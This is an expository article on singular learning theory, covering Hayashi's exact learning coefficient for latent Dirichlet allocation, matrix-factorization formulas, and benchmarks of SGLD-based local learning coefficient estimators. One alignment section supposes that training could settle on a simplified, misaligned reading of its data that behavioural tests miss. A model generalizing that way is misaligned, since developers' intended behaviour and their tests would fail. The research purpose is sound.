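# Naoki Hayashi's exact learning coefficients as reference points in singular learning theory for alignment

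## What is a learning coefficient, and why do alignment researchers measure it?

The learning coefficient, λ, measures how complex a statistical model is relative to the process that generated its data. It comes from singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of Bayesian learning that Sumio Watanabe has developed for over two decades, and it determines how fast a Bayesian learner's predictions improve with more data. Mathematicians know its exact value for only a few kinds of model. Naoki Hayashi's *The Exact Asymptotic Form of Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2020) gives the value for latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a model of the topics in a collection of texts. More recently, researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want, have begun to estimate a local version of λ in neural networks. Nobody knows the true value for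 these networks, so researchers first test their estimation methods on models whose exact λ is known.

### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each setting w of its d parameters. In a neural network, w is the full list of weights. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) follows Watanabe in calling a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix records how much the distribution changes when the parameters move slightly. A model that fails either condition is singular.

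Ordinary linear regression is regular, while neural networks are singular, partly because different weights can produce the same function. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and block negative ones, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. One can't simply discard such redundant directions and treat the network as regular, because the amount and kind of freedom to vary the weights without changing the function differ across the parameter space. Solutions with more of this freedom are called more degenerate.

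To compare a model with the truth, write q(x) for the distribution that really generated the data. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x|w)] dx

is never negative, and it is zero exactly where the model reproduces q. It differs from the expected log loss only by a constant, so a picture of K is a picture of the loss landscape. In a regular model K has a single zero at the bottom of a quadratic bowl. In a singular model the zeros can form curves or surfaces that cross one another, and at a crossing no bowl fits.

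The learning coefficient appears in two laws, which take their simplest form when some parameter reproduces the truth exactly. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior density φ(w) and reweights it by how well each w accounts for n data points. The free energy Fₙ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over the prior, gives to those data. Statisticians use it to choose between models, and lower is better. As Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, sets out, it behaves for large n like

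Fₙ = nSₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

up to terms that stay bounded. Sₙ is the average of −log q over the data, a cost that no model can escape. The charge for complexity is λ log n, and the whole number m, the multiplicity, corrects it slightly.

The other law is that the expected generalization error, meaning the KL divergence from the true distribution q to the learner's averaged prediction, is λ/n to leading order. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, gives the identity that connects the two laws. The expected error after n data points equals the growth in expected free energy from n to n + 1, minus the entropy of q. The λ log n term in the free energy therefore contributes λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, which is about λ/n.

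A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2 and m = 1, so its complexity is half its parameter count. If the prior is positive on the optimal parameters, a singular model's λ is at most d/2 and often far lower. In this Bayesian setting, a network with a million weights and λ = 1,000 would generalize like a regular model with 2,000 parameters.

### Volume, and two examples

Geometrically, λ is an exponent in the rate at which the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks. As ε approaches zero, the prior-weighted volume of parameters with K(w) < ε shrinks like ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1). A small λ means that nearly optimal parameters are plentiful. Lau and colleagues interpret λ, when m = 1, as the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter when halving an already small error.

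With n data points, a learner can barely distinguish the truth from any parameter with K below about 1/n. The prior volume of that set is roughly n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Its negative logarithm, λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, is the complexity term of the free energy in the first law.

Two small models show the difference between the regular and the singular case. In the first, which is regular, y is pure noise, and a learner tries to predict it as ax₁ + bx₂ from two independent inputs. With unit variances, K is (a² + b²)/2, and we can drop the half because constant factors do not affect λ. The parameters with K < ε then fill a disc of area πε. The exponent of ε is 1, so λ = 1, which equals d/2 because the model has d = 2 parameters.

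A learner with one input x that predicts y as abx is a two-layer linear network with one unit in each layer. Here K is (ab)², again up to a constant, so it is zero along both axes and the optimal parameters form a cross. On the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, the fraction of the area with K < ε is √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At ε = 0.0001, the low-loss region takes up 5.6% of this square, compared with 0.008% for the disc in the first model.

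The effective dimension is 2λ, which is 1 for this model. Counting parameters gives 2, which would suggest λ = 1. Counting the directions in which the loss curves gives 0 at the centre of the cross, because every second derivative of K is zero there. Liam Carroll's explainer *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* rightly calls that result ridiculous. The multiplicity also matters, at least at ordinary sample sizes. With 10,000 data points, the complexity penalty is 9.2 for the first model and 2.4 for the second. Without the log log n term, the second model's penalty would be 4.6.

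### The exact method

In these examples one can compute the areas directly. The general method goes through the zeta function of the model,

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw,

which one extends from positive z to the whole complex plane. The extended function has poles, points where it blows up, and all of them lie on the negative real axis. The largest pole is at −λ, and its order is m. This works because the zeta function is a transform (the Mellin transform) of the density of parameters at each loss level, so that a pole of order m at −λ corresponds exactly to the volume law above.

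For the cross, with a uniform prior on the square, the integral splits into two identical factors of 1/(2z + 1), so ζ(z) = 1/(2z + 1)², which has a double pole at z = −1/2. For the bowl, with a uniform prior on the unit disc, polar coordinates give ζ(z) = 1/(z + 1), which has a simple pole at z = −1.

The cross was easy because K is a single product of powers of the coordinates. The bowl is a sum, and so are the divergences of most interesting models. Here a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, resolution of singularities, comes in. It guarantees a change of variables w = g(u) after which, in each of finitely many coordinate patches, K is a product u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), and the prior times the volume factor of the change of variables is a product u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d), up to signs and a positive factor. Each coordinate then contributes an integral of u^(2kz+h), which has its pole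 at z = −(h + 1)/(2k). The largest pole wins, so

λ = min (h + 1)/(2k),

where the minimum runs over all coordinates and patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates in any one patch that attain it. Algebraic geometers call this number the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). It equals the learning coefficient when the prior is positive on the optimal parameters.

For the bowl, substituting a = u and b = uv gives K = u²(1 + v²), and the area element da db becomes |u| du dv. The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so it can be ignored. Then u has k = 1 and h = 1, which gives λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. A second patch, with the roles of a and b swapped, gives the same value. The cross needs no substitution. Both coordinates have k = 1 and h = 0, so each gives 1/2, and the tie makes m = 2. Two rules in Watanabe's review confirm both values of λ. For functions of separate parameters, the coefficient of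 a sum is the sum of the coefficients, and the coefficient of a product is the smaller of the two. Since a² and b² each have λ = 1/2, a² + b² has λ = 1 and a²b² has λ = 1/2.

Substitutions of the kind used for the bowl are called blow-ups, and Hironaka's theorem says that a finite sequence of them always suffices. Finding the sequence for a real model is hard because K involves every parameter at once, each blow-up produces several patches that may need further blow-ups, and a useful theorem has to cover every size of the model. A shortcut exists when the exponents in K satisfy a non-degeneracy condition, but many models do not meet it. The answer also depends on the true relationship behind the data. If the data in the second example followed y = cx with c ≠ 0, the cross would become a hyperbola with no crossing point, and m would fall to 1. The mathematician Daniel Murfet told the podcast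 host Daniel Filan, in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that much of the theory had advanced at a rate of about one PhD student per model. Some of the published results are only upper bounds.

### From the whole model to one trained network

Different optimal parameters can have different exponents, and the model's global coefficient λ is the smallest of them, because the most degenerate points contribute the most volume. For example, K = a²b⁴ behaves like a² near the point a = 0, b = 1, where the exponent is 1/2, and like b⁴ near a = 1, b = 0, where the exponent is 1/4. The global coefficient is 1/4.

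But training produces one set of weights, which may be far from the global minimum. Lau and colleagues therefore use the local learning coefficient (LLC), which applies the same volume law inside a small ball around one local minimum of the loss. In the example, the LLC is 1/2 at the first point and 1/4 at the second. The minimum need not be global, because the definition uses the loss relative to its value at the centre of the ball. Researchers can estimate the LLC by sampling weights near the trained ones, for instance with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds noise to ordinary training steps.

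The local version also describes how solutions compete. The free energy of a region is roughly n times its loss plus its LLC times log n. Suppose solution U has a loss 0.001 higher than solution V's but an LLC 50 lower. The posterior favours U, the simpler but less accurate solution, until n/log n passes 50,000, at around 670,000 data points, and then switches to V. Watanabe calls such a jump a phase transition.

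### The argument for alignment

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that Murfet co-wrote, applies this picture to AI systems. It starts from the observation that most alignment techniques work by changing the training data, either explicitly, as in fine-tuning on chosen examples, or in effect, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways and behave differently in new situations, so the right data may not produce the behaviour developers hope for. Behavioural tests cannot rule out such differences, because they cover only the situations that somebody thought to test.

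Alignment researchers are therefore interested in what lies between data and behaviour. In his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), Jesse Hoogland proposes that the data and architecture determine the geometry of the loss landscape, the geometry shapes the course of training, and training determines the algorithms the network ends up with. If so, one might be able to infer something about the algorithms from the geometry. Hoogland presents this as a hypothesis, and his simplest illustration is a "dead" ReLU unit, one that never activates. Its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the output, so the unused unit makes the landscape more degenerate. The LLC is the natural first thing to measure because the theory already ties it to generalization.

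Murfet expects networks to robustly encode regularities that explain a great many examples, such as arithmetic. He worries that the patterns developers add to make a model behave well may be encoded less robustly and fail first when conditions change, and he would like a theory that can distinguish the two kinds of pattern. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add a concern about the competition between U and V. If U is a simplified, misaligned reading of the training data and V is the intended one, a learner could settle on U even though V is the best solution given the data.

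This last step is a proof of concept. The theorems describe a Bayesian posterior as data accumulate, whereas developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, and no theorem equates the two. The best evidence offered that the trade-off carries over is a study of small transformers (the architecture behind language models) trained on linear regression problems. Training first approached a simpler, general solution with a lower estimated LLC, then moved to a memorizing one with a higher estimate. A low LLC therefore doesn't by itself indicate good or bad behaviour, and anyone who wants to use it for alignment needs other evidence about what the network has learned.

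When Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel asked Murfet what SLT could offer alignment, Murfet said he did not think it was useful, but he changed his mind after reading more about the problem. In 2023 Gietelink Oldenziel, Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden launched Timaeus, a research organization built around Murfet's agenda, with a first grant of $142,000. In 2026 its researchers joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to form Resolution, a nonprofit first called Sequent, which hopes to raise $100–150 million initially. SLT is one of several research approaches there, and the founders write that any of them could fail. They expect SLT to help show when to intervene during training. They look to other research, on how humans can supervise systems more capable than themselves, to decide what behaviour to aim for.

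## Which learning coefficients did Hayashi find, and how?

Naoki Hayashi studied singular models as a doctoral student of Watanabe's at the Tokyo Institute of Technology. His main exact result is the learning coefficient λ of latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). It builds on a 2005 result by Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe, who found λ for matrix factorization (MF). Hayashi writes in *The Exact Asymptotic Form of Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation* that, of the singular models he surveys, MF was until then the only one whose λ was known exactly in every case.

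### Matrix factorization

In MF the truth is an M×N matrix of rank r, and the learner models it as a product AB, where A is M×H and B is H×N. A two-layer linear network with N inputs, H hidden units and M outputs leads to the same problem. In both, K has the same λ as ||AB − A₀B₀||², the sum of the squared differences between the entries of AB and those of the true matrix A₀B₀. Since r is unknown, the learner may have more than the r hidden units needed to represent the true matrix. The formula for λ, which Hayashi and Watanabe (2017) restate in *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, gives the amount that the extra units add to λ.

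| Condition | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| N + r ≤ M + H, M + r ≤ N + H and H + r ≤ M + N | [2(H + r)(M + N) − (M − N)² − (H + r)²]/8, plus 1/8 if M + N + H + r is odd | 1 if the sum is even, 2 if odd |
| M + H < N + r | [HM + r(N − H)]/2 | 1 |
| N + H < M + r | [HN + r(M − H)]/2 | 1 |
| M + N < H + r | MN/2 | 1 |

With M = N = H = 1, the formula reproduces the earlier values for the cross (r = 0) and the hyperbola (r = 1).

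For M = N = H = 10 and r = 2, the first row gives λ = (2 · 12 · 20 − 12²)/8 = 42. The model has 200 parameters, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 100.

The 42 is half the number of directions that raise the loss, which is 84 out of 200. Two hidden units are enough to reproduce the truth, and the 10×10 matrices of rank 2 form a family with 36 dimensions, which accounts for 36 of the 84. The other eight units are spare, so their joint contribution must vanish in the eight input and eight output directions that the truth leaves free. The least restrictive way to do this is to set the outgoing weights of four spare units and the incoming weights of the other four to zero in those directions. That imposes 64 conditions, but 16 of them are offset because the spare units can be mixed with one another without changing the product, which leaves 48. When M = N and the number of spare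 units is odd, the units can't be split evenly. Two uneven splits are then equally good, and their solution families cross, so the multiplicity is 2.

Adding hidden units raises λ more and more slowly. In this example, λ stops rising at MN/2 = 50, or one half for each entry of the matrix, once H reaches 17. At H = 17, half the parameter count is 170.

### Non-negative factors: mostly bounds

People who use MF to find patterns in data often restrict the factors to make them easier to interpret. In non-negative MF, for example, no entry of A or B may be negative, so one pattern in a table of purchases cannot cancel another. Hayashi's doctoral thesis is about how such restrictions change λ (Hayashi (2021), *Statistical Learning Theory of Parameter-Restricted Singular Models*).

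For non-negative MF, Hayashi and Watanabe proved an upper bound,

λ ≤ ½[(H − H₀) min(M, N) + H₀(M + N − 1)].

Here H₀ is the non-negative rank, the smallest inner dimension with which non-negative factors can reproduce the true matrix. The bound is exact when H = H₀ = 1, where it agrees with ordinary MF, and when the true matrix is zero. When the true matrix is zero, λ = H min(M, N)/2, which can exceed the MF value. For 5×5 matrices with H = 5, it is 12.5, compared with 9.5 for MF. Non-negative terms sum to zero only if every term is zero, so the spare units can no longer cancel one another. The non-negativity constraint raises λ by removing these degenerate solutions, even though the number of parameters stays the same.

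In general, the learning coefficient lies between the MF value and the upper bound. For 5×5 matrices with H = H₀ = r = 2, these bounds are 8 and 9. The gap can be much wider when the ordinary rank is below the non-negative rank. For 4×4 matrices with H = H₀ = 4 and r = 3, the bounds are 8 and 14.

Hayashi and Watanabe (2017), in *Experimental Analysis of Real Log Canonical Threshold in Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, estimated where in this range λ falls by sampling from the posterior. Their estimates matched the value for ordinary MF when the two ranks were equal and were higher when the ranks differed. These results suggest a pattern, but nobody had proved it when Hayashi finished his thesis, which lists the exact value as an important open problem.

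### From topics to matrices

LDA treats a document as a mixture of topics. Suppose there are M words in the vocabulary, N documents and H topics. Column k of A gives the probability of each word under topic k, and column j of B gives the share of each topic in document j. The (i, j) entry of AB is then the probability that a word drawn from document j is word i. The entries of A and B are non-negative, as before, but each column must now also sum to one, which makes the matrices stochastic. The sample size n is the total number of words in the documents.

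Hayashi and Watanabe (2019), in *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error in Topic Model and Stochastic Matrix Factorization*, proved that LDA has the same λ as stochastic MF, the problem of fitting AB to A₀B₀ by least squares with stochastic factors. With H₀ now the true number of topics, they also proved a first bound,

λ ≤ ½[M − 1 + (H₀ − 1)(M + N − 3) + (H − H₀) min(M − 1, N)].

The earlier work gave exact learning coefficients only for a one-topic model fitted to data from one topic, and for a two-topic model fitted to data from one or two topics. Hayashi then found the exact coefficient for any number of topics.

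The main idea of the proof appears in the case of two words, two documents and two topics, where the truth needs only one topic. Let a₁ and a₂ be the probabilities of the first word under the two topics, and b₁ and b₂ the shares of topic 1 in the two documents. The model gives the first word the probability a₂ + (a₁ − a₂)bⱼ in document j, while the true probability is some p in both documents. Write x for the error in document 1, u for a₁ − a₂ and v for b₂ − b₁. The error in document 2 is then x + uv. The loss behaves like x² + (x + uv)², which has the same λ as x² + (uv)². The ordinary direction x and the cross uv = 0 each contribute 1/2 to λ, so λ = 1 and m = 2, whereas d/2 = 2. Although probabilities cannot be negative, u and v are differences between probabilities and can have either sign.

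*The Exact Asymptotic Form of Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation* carries this out in general, in four steps.

1. Replace the KL divergence by ||AB − A₀B₀||². Each is at most a constant times the other, so λ stays the same.
2. Use the sums to remove variables. The last entry of each column is one minus the others, so the last row of errors is minus the sum of the other rows. Its squares don't change λ, and one can drop them. Each document keeps M − 1 errors.
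3. Take differences. Subtract the last topic from every other topic and the first document from every other document, and treat the errors in the first document as new variables x₁, …, x_(M−1). These substitutions preserve volume, and the new variables can be positive or negative, so the sign constraints no longer bind.
4. The loss now behaves like Σxᵢ² + ||UV − U₀V₀||², where U is (M − 1)×(H − 1) and V is (H − 1)×(N − 1). The second term is an ordinary MF problem. It shares no variables with the first, so the two coefficients add.

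The result is

λ_LDA = (M − 1)/2 + λ_MF(M − 1, N − 1, H − 1, r),

where r is the rank of U₀V₀. To form U₀, Hayashi takes the true topic matrix A₀, drops its last row and subtracts the last topic from the others. To form V₀, he takes the true B₀, drops its last row and subtracts the first document from the others. The columns of U₀V₀ then record how the word probabilities in each document differ from those in the first document. So r counts the independent ways in which the documents differ, and r + 1 is the ordinary rank of A₀B₀. Inserting the MF formula and simplifying gives

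λ_LDA = λ_MF(M, N, H, r + 1) − N/2.

The N/2 can be interpreted as the contribution of N numbers that don't have to be learned. The word probabilities in each document sum to one, so the last follows from the rest. An unrestricted factorization would have to learn these N numbers from data, and each would add the usual 1/2 to λ. Hayashi warns that this interpretation is not a proof, since λ depends on the two factors and not only on their product. Constraints that remove dimensions, as here, can lower λ, but non-negative MF shows that constraints that only cut away part of the parameter space can raise it.

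### The formula against a simulation

Hayashi tested the formula on a small artificial problem with M = 10 words, N = 5 documents, H₀ = 2 true topics and r = 1. He fitted models with H = 2 to 5 topics. The third row of the MF table applies to all four models, so λ = ½[5H + 2(10 − H) − 5] = 7.5 + 1.5H.

| Topics fitted (H) | d/2 | 2019 upper bound | Exact λ | Estimate (mean ± standard deviation) |
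|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.79 ± 0.86 |
| 3 | 18.5 | 13 | 12 | 12.25 ± 0.95 |
| 4 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 13.5 | 13.57 ± 1.04 |
| 5 | 32.5 | 18 | 15 | 14.80 ± 1.14 |

An extra topic adds 14 parameters, which raises d/2 by 7 but λ by only 1.5. At 12 topics, λ stops increasing and stays at (MN − N)/2 = 22.5.

To estimate λ, Hayashi generated n = 1,000 words from the true model and drew parameters from the posterior by Gibbs sampling, which updates one group of variables at a time given the others. He measured the generalization error G on 200,000 fresh words. A single measurement of G is noisy, so he combined it with the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), W, which is Watanabe's estimate of generalization loss from the training data alone. When G is high by chance, W tends to be low by about the same amount. If S is the average of −log q on the training data, then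 G + W − S is close to 2λ/n, so he estimated λ as n(G + W − S)/2. He averaged this estimate over 100 simulated data sets for each number of topics.

All four exact values lie within one standard deviation of the estimates, and Hayashi concludes that theory and experiment are consistent. This test is lenient because the standard deviations describe single runs. The average of 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.1, so the estimate for two topics is more than three standard errors too high. But the discrepancy is under 3% of λ, and a formula for infinite n needn't hold exactly at n = 1,000. The simulation clearly distinguishes the exact λ from d/2 in every case, and from the 2019 bound wherever the two differ. It doesn't test the other rows of the formula, including the cases with m = 2, which only the proof supports.

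### Conditions and uses

The theorem assumes that the model contains the true distribution, so the learner must use at least as many topics as that distribution has. Hayashi defends this assumption as practical because, with a finite sample, a large enough model often appears to contain the true distribution, and one needs λ precisely when choosing between adequate and oversized models. He also assumes that A₀ and B₀ have full rank. If there are no more true topics than words or documents, r is then H₀ − 1, and the gap between two kinds of rank that complicates non-negative MF does not arise.

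The sizes M, N and H stay fixed as n grows, so in LDA the documents get longer but their number stays the same. When an examiner asked whether the theory could handle a model that grows in proportion to the data, Hayashi said it currently could not.

The theorem requires a prior that is positive and bounded on the optimal parameters. LDA usually uses a Dirichlet prior, and the theorem covers the uniform one. Other Dirichlet densities can vanish or diverge where a probability is zero, and Hayashi leaves their effect on λ open. An example from non-negative MF suggests the effect could be large. *Variational Approximation Error in Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Hayashi, 2020) uses gamma priors, whose density at u behaves like u^(φ−1) near zero. If the true matrix is zero and both factors have the same φ, then λ = φH min(M, N)/2. For 5×5 matrices with H = 5, changing φ from 1 to 1/2 halves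 λ from 12.5 to 6.25, because the prior then puts more mass near the degenerate solutions.

The exact value is most directly useful for choosing the number of topics. The standard Bayesian information criterion (BIC) uses a complexity penalty of (d/2) log n. In the test problem with n = 1,000, going from two topics to five raises that penalty by 145, while λ log n rises by only 31. BIC therefore tends to choose too few topics. In 2017 Mathias Drton and Martyn Plummer proposed a singular version, sBIC, which uses λ instead of d/2. Since λ depends on the unknown true distribution, sBIC combines the values of λ for the different candidate distributions. It requires formulas such as Hayashi's but no posterior sampling.

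The exact value also gives a lower bound on how much Bayesian averaging reduces error compared with choosing a single best parameter. Watanabe proved that in singular models, the error of maximum likelihood or maximum posterior estimates falls as μ/n, with μ greater than d/2. In the test problem with five topics, the Bayesian error is therefore smaller by at least 17.5/n to leading order. This means an exact λ does not give the error of a model trained to a single parameter.

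### Linear networks with labelled concepts

Hayashi later returned to linear networks with Yoshihide Sawada. In *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure* (2023), they studied networks whose hidden units must match concepts that people have labelled. For example, a network that grades arthritis from X-rays might first predict a doctor's clinical findings and then compute the grade from them.

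With K concepts, the loss behaves like ||AB − A₀B₀||² + ||B − B₀||². The labels determine B, and B then determines A if no concept is a linear combination of the others. In that case only one parameter is optimal, so the model is regular, with λ = (M + N)K/2. Labeling all ten hidden units in the earlier 10–10–10 example raises λ from 42 to 100.

Most of the difference in that comparison comes from the task, however, because the labelled network has to predict the concepts as well as the output. Hayashi and Sawada also consider a multitask network, which predicts the concepts alongside the output instead of computing the output from them. Its λ follows the ordinary MF formula, with M + K outputs in place of M. At the same width and with the same data, its λ is also 100, even though it remains singular. For a network with only a partial concept bottleneck, *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization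 Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (2024) gives an upper bound but no exact value.

All of this work is on Bayesian statistics, not alignment. Hayashi and Sawada come closest to alignment when they argue that singular learning theory can help provide a foundation for "responsible" AI, because methods for making models interpretable often restrict the parameters, and the theory can determine how a restriction affects learning.

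## How are estimators tested against exact values?

Hayashi used a sampler to check his formula for λ. Researchers who estimate the LLC of neural networks need to check the sampler instead, so they run it on a model whose λ is already known exactly and compare its estimate with that value. These exact values have come mainly from Aoyagi's work on linear networks, not from Hayashi's on topic models.

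### The estimator

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC at a trained parameter w* as

λ̂ = nβ (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

Here Lₙ is the average loss on the n training examples, and E is an average over random weights w with density proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)||w − w*||²).

The first term in the exponent gives more probability to weights with a low loss. The second, a Gaussian term of strength γ, keeps w near w*. The estimator therefore measures how much the loss rises, on average, from w* to weights sampled near it. This rise is small in a very degenerate region.

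If we take m = 1 and ignore the pull, we can see why this gives λ. The volume of parameters with excess loss below x grows like x^λ. Weighting parameters with excess loss x by exp(−nβx) gives the excess loss a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying this mean by nβ gives λ.

Watanabe chose β = 1/log n. With β = 1, the typical excess loss would be about λ/n, which for small λ is about the same size as the random error in Lₙ. With β = 1/log n, the typical excess loss is λ log n/n, which slowly outgrows the error as n increases. The remaining random error, relative to λ, is of order 1/√(2λ log n). For a million data points, that is about 27% when λ = 1/2 and 3% when λ = 42.

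Nobody can compute the average exactly for a large network, so Lau and colleagues approximate it with SGLD:

1. Start at w = w*.
2. Draw a random minibatch of training examples, and compute its average loss at w and the gradient g of that loss.
3. Record the loss.
4. Change w by −(δ/2)[nβg + γ(w − w*)], where δ is the step size, and add Gaussian noise of variance δ to every coordinate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times. Discard the early losses, from before the average settled, and use the mean of the rest as E[Lₙ(w)].

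This takes about as much compute as the same number of ordinary training steps, but the result depends on the settings. If δ is too small, the weights don't get far enough from w* before the run ends, and the estimate is too low. If δ is too large, numerical errors raise the estimate or make the run diverge. If the pull toward w* is weak, the weights may drift to a place with a lower loss than w*, which can make the estimate negative. If the pull is very strong, the loss has little effect on how the weights move. Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10 when a run goes wrong, and a chain long enough for the recorded loss to stop rising.

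### What a perfect sampler would return

Watanabe proved that the estimator is unbiased in the limit of infinite n, for exact sampling in a bounded region. At finite n it can be well off. Take the cross from the first section, K = (ab)², with a uniform prior on the unit square and no noise in the loss. Writing t for nβ, the expected estimate is very nearly

1/2 − 1/(log t + 1.96).

At n = 10⁶ the estimate is 0.42, although λ is 0.5. Halving the error would take about a trillion data points. The error arises because the multiplicity, m = 2, adds a logarithmic factor to the volume law, which makes the exponent look smaller over any finite range. To leading order the error depends on m but not on λ, so it matters more for toy models than for networks whose λ is in the hundreds.

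The Gaussian pull also affects the estimate. Its tails extend over the whole parameter space, so Watanabe's theorem doesn't strictly cover it, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the pull leaves λ unchanged under suitable conditions on γ. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) derives the exact expectation for the cross when the pull replaces the uniform prior. With n = 10⁶ and w* at the crossing point, the formula gives 0.43 for γ = 1 but only 0.28 for γ = 100. An estimate can therefore miss the exact λ even when the sampler is accurate.

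### Aoyagi's formula for deep linear networks

Furman and Lau (2024) report in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that the first version of Lau and colleagues' work, in 2023, recovered true values only for models with two parameters. A harder test became possible in 2024, when Aoyagi published the learning coefficient of deep linear networks (DLNs). Her formula extends the MF result from a product of two matrices to a product of any number of matrices.

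Let the network have N inputs and M outputs, and let the true matrix have rank r. Give each layer, including the input and output, a spare width s, which is its width minus r. Now select the narrowest layers, ℓ + 1 of them, so that the sum S of their spare widths is at least ℓ times the spare width of each selected layer and less than ℓ times that of any other layer. Then

λ = r(M + N − r)/2 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) − (ℓ − 1)S²/(4ℓ) + ½ Σ sᵢsⱼ,

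where the last sum runs over pairs of selected layers, and a is the whole number from 1 to ℓ for which S − a is a multiple of ℓ. The first term is the cost of learning a matrix of rank r. The others give the cost of the spare units.

Take four layers of width 10, joined by three weight matrices, and a true matrix of rank 2. Every spare width is 8 and the selection includes all four layers, so ℓ = 3, S = 32 and a = 2. The formula gives

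λ = 18 + 1/6 − 170⅔ + 192 = 39.5.

The network has 300 parameters, so d/2 is 150. With two matrices of the same width, λ is 42 and d/2 is 100. The third matrix adds 100 parameters but lowers λ, because it adds more ways to change the weights without changing the product. More matrices keep lowering λ until there are eight, after which it stays at 36.

### Random networks with up to 100 million parameters

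Furman and Lau's tests on deep linear networks became part of *The Local Learning Coefficient*, a 2025 conference paper. Lau and colleagues generated networks with random depths, widths and true weights, and with probability one half they reduced a matrix to a random lower rank. They then ran SGLD from the true weights and compared the estimate with Aoyagi's exact λ.

| Parameters (order of magnitude) | Hidden layers | Widths | SGLD steps | Step size | Runs |
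|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 50,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 50,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 50,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 50,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 54 |

Across these 545 runs, the estimates closely followed Aoyagi's values, from the smallest networks to the largest. They remained close when Lau and colleagues started from weights found by ordinary training, as in practice.

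Some runs failed because the chain diverged. Lau and colleagues tuned the settings once for each size class, not for each network, and stress that different sizes need separate tuning. They recommend choosing the step size with a diagnostic from an older sampler, which estimates how often that sampler would have accepted the proposed steps. The diagnostic doesn't require the true λ. But their tuning advice comes largely from experience with DLNs, where they knew the true λ, so the advice had an advantage in this test that it lacks elsewhere. The data were also easier than real data because the outputs contained no noise, which removes most of the random error in Lₙ.

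A more basic flaw was that Aoyagi's formula gives the global learning coefficient, which is only a lower bound on the local learning coefficient (LLC) at a randomly chosen optimal point. Lau and colleagues noted this difference but did not expect it to be large.

The two-matrix example shows how large the difference can be. Let A and B be 10×10 matrices whose product must equal a given matrix C of rank 2. If A is invertible, B must be A⁻¹C. Near such a point, all 100 entries of the product can vary independently, so the LLC is 50, not 42. If A has rank 9, 8 or 7, the LLC is 46.5, 44 or 42.5, and the same holds with A and B exchanged. The LLC equals 42 only when neither matrix has a rank above 6. An estimator that returned 42 at a point where A is invertible would have appeared exact but been 16% too low. Since about half of the matrices in the test kept their full rank, such points must have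 been common.

The test is still useful because, when all layers have the same width, the LLC at any optimal point is less than twice Aoyagi's value. That discrepancy is small in a test that spans five orders of magnitude in network size. The results are good evidence that the estimator gets the scale of the LLC right and doesn't merely count parameters, but they can't establish that it is accurate to within 10 or 20%.

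### Test points with exact local values

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, identified the flaw and built a benchmark that avoids it. They rely on work by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi, who showed how the ranks of the weight matrices and of the products of neighbouring matrices determine the LLC at each optimal point of a DLN with equal widths.

The benchmark has two kinds of test point. At a "special" point, every weight matrix has the same rank as the true matrix. The different families of solutions all meet there, so the LLC takes its minimum and Aoyagi's formula applies. Hitchcock and Hoogland make these points by starting with matrices that have r ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then applying random changes of basis, which preserve the LLC. They make "generic" points by choosing the ranks at random. These points tend to be less degenerate,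 and finding their LLC requires solving a series of integer optimization problems. The number of problems grows so fast that the generic tests only go up to about 10,000 parameters, while the special ones go up to 100 million.

The comparison covered five samplers: plain SGLD, two that adapt their steps to recent gradients (RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD), and two that add momentum, so that each step partly continues the previous one (SGHMC and SGNHT).

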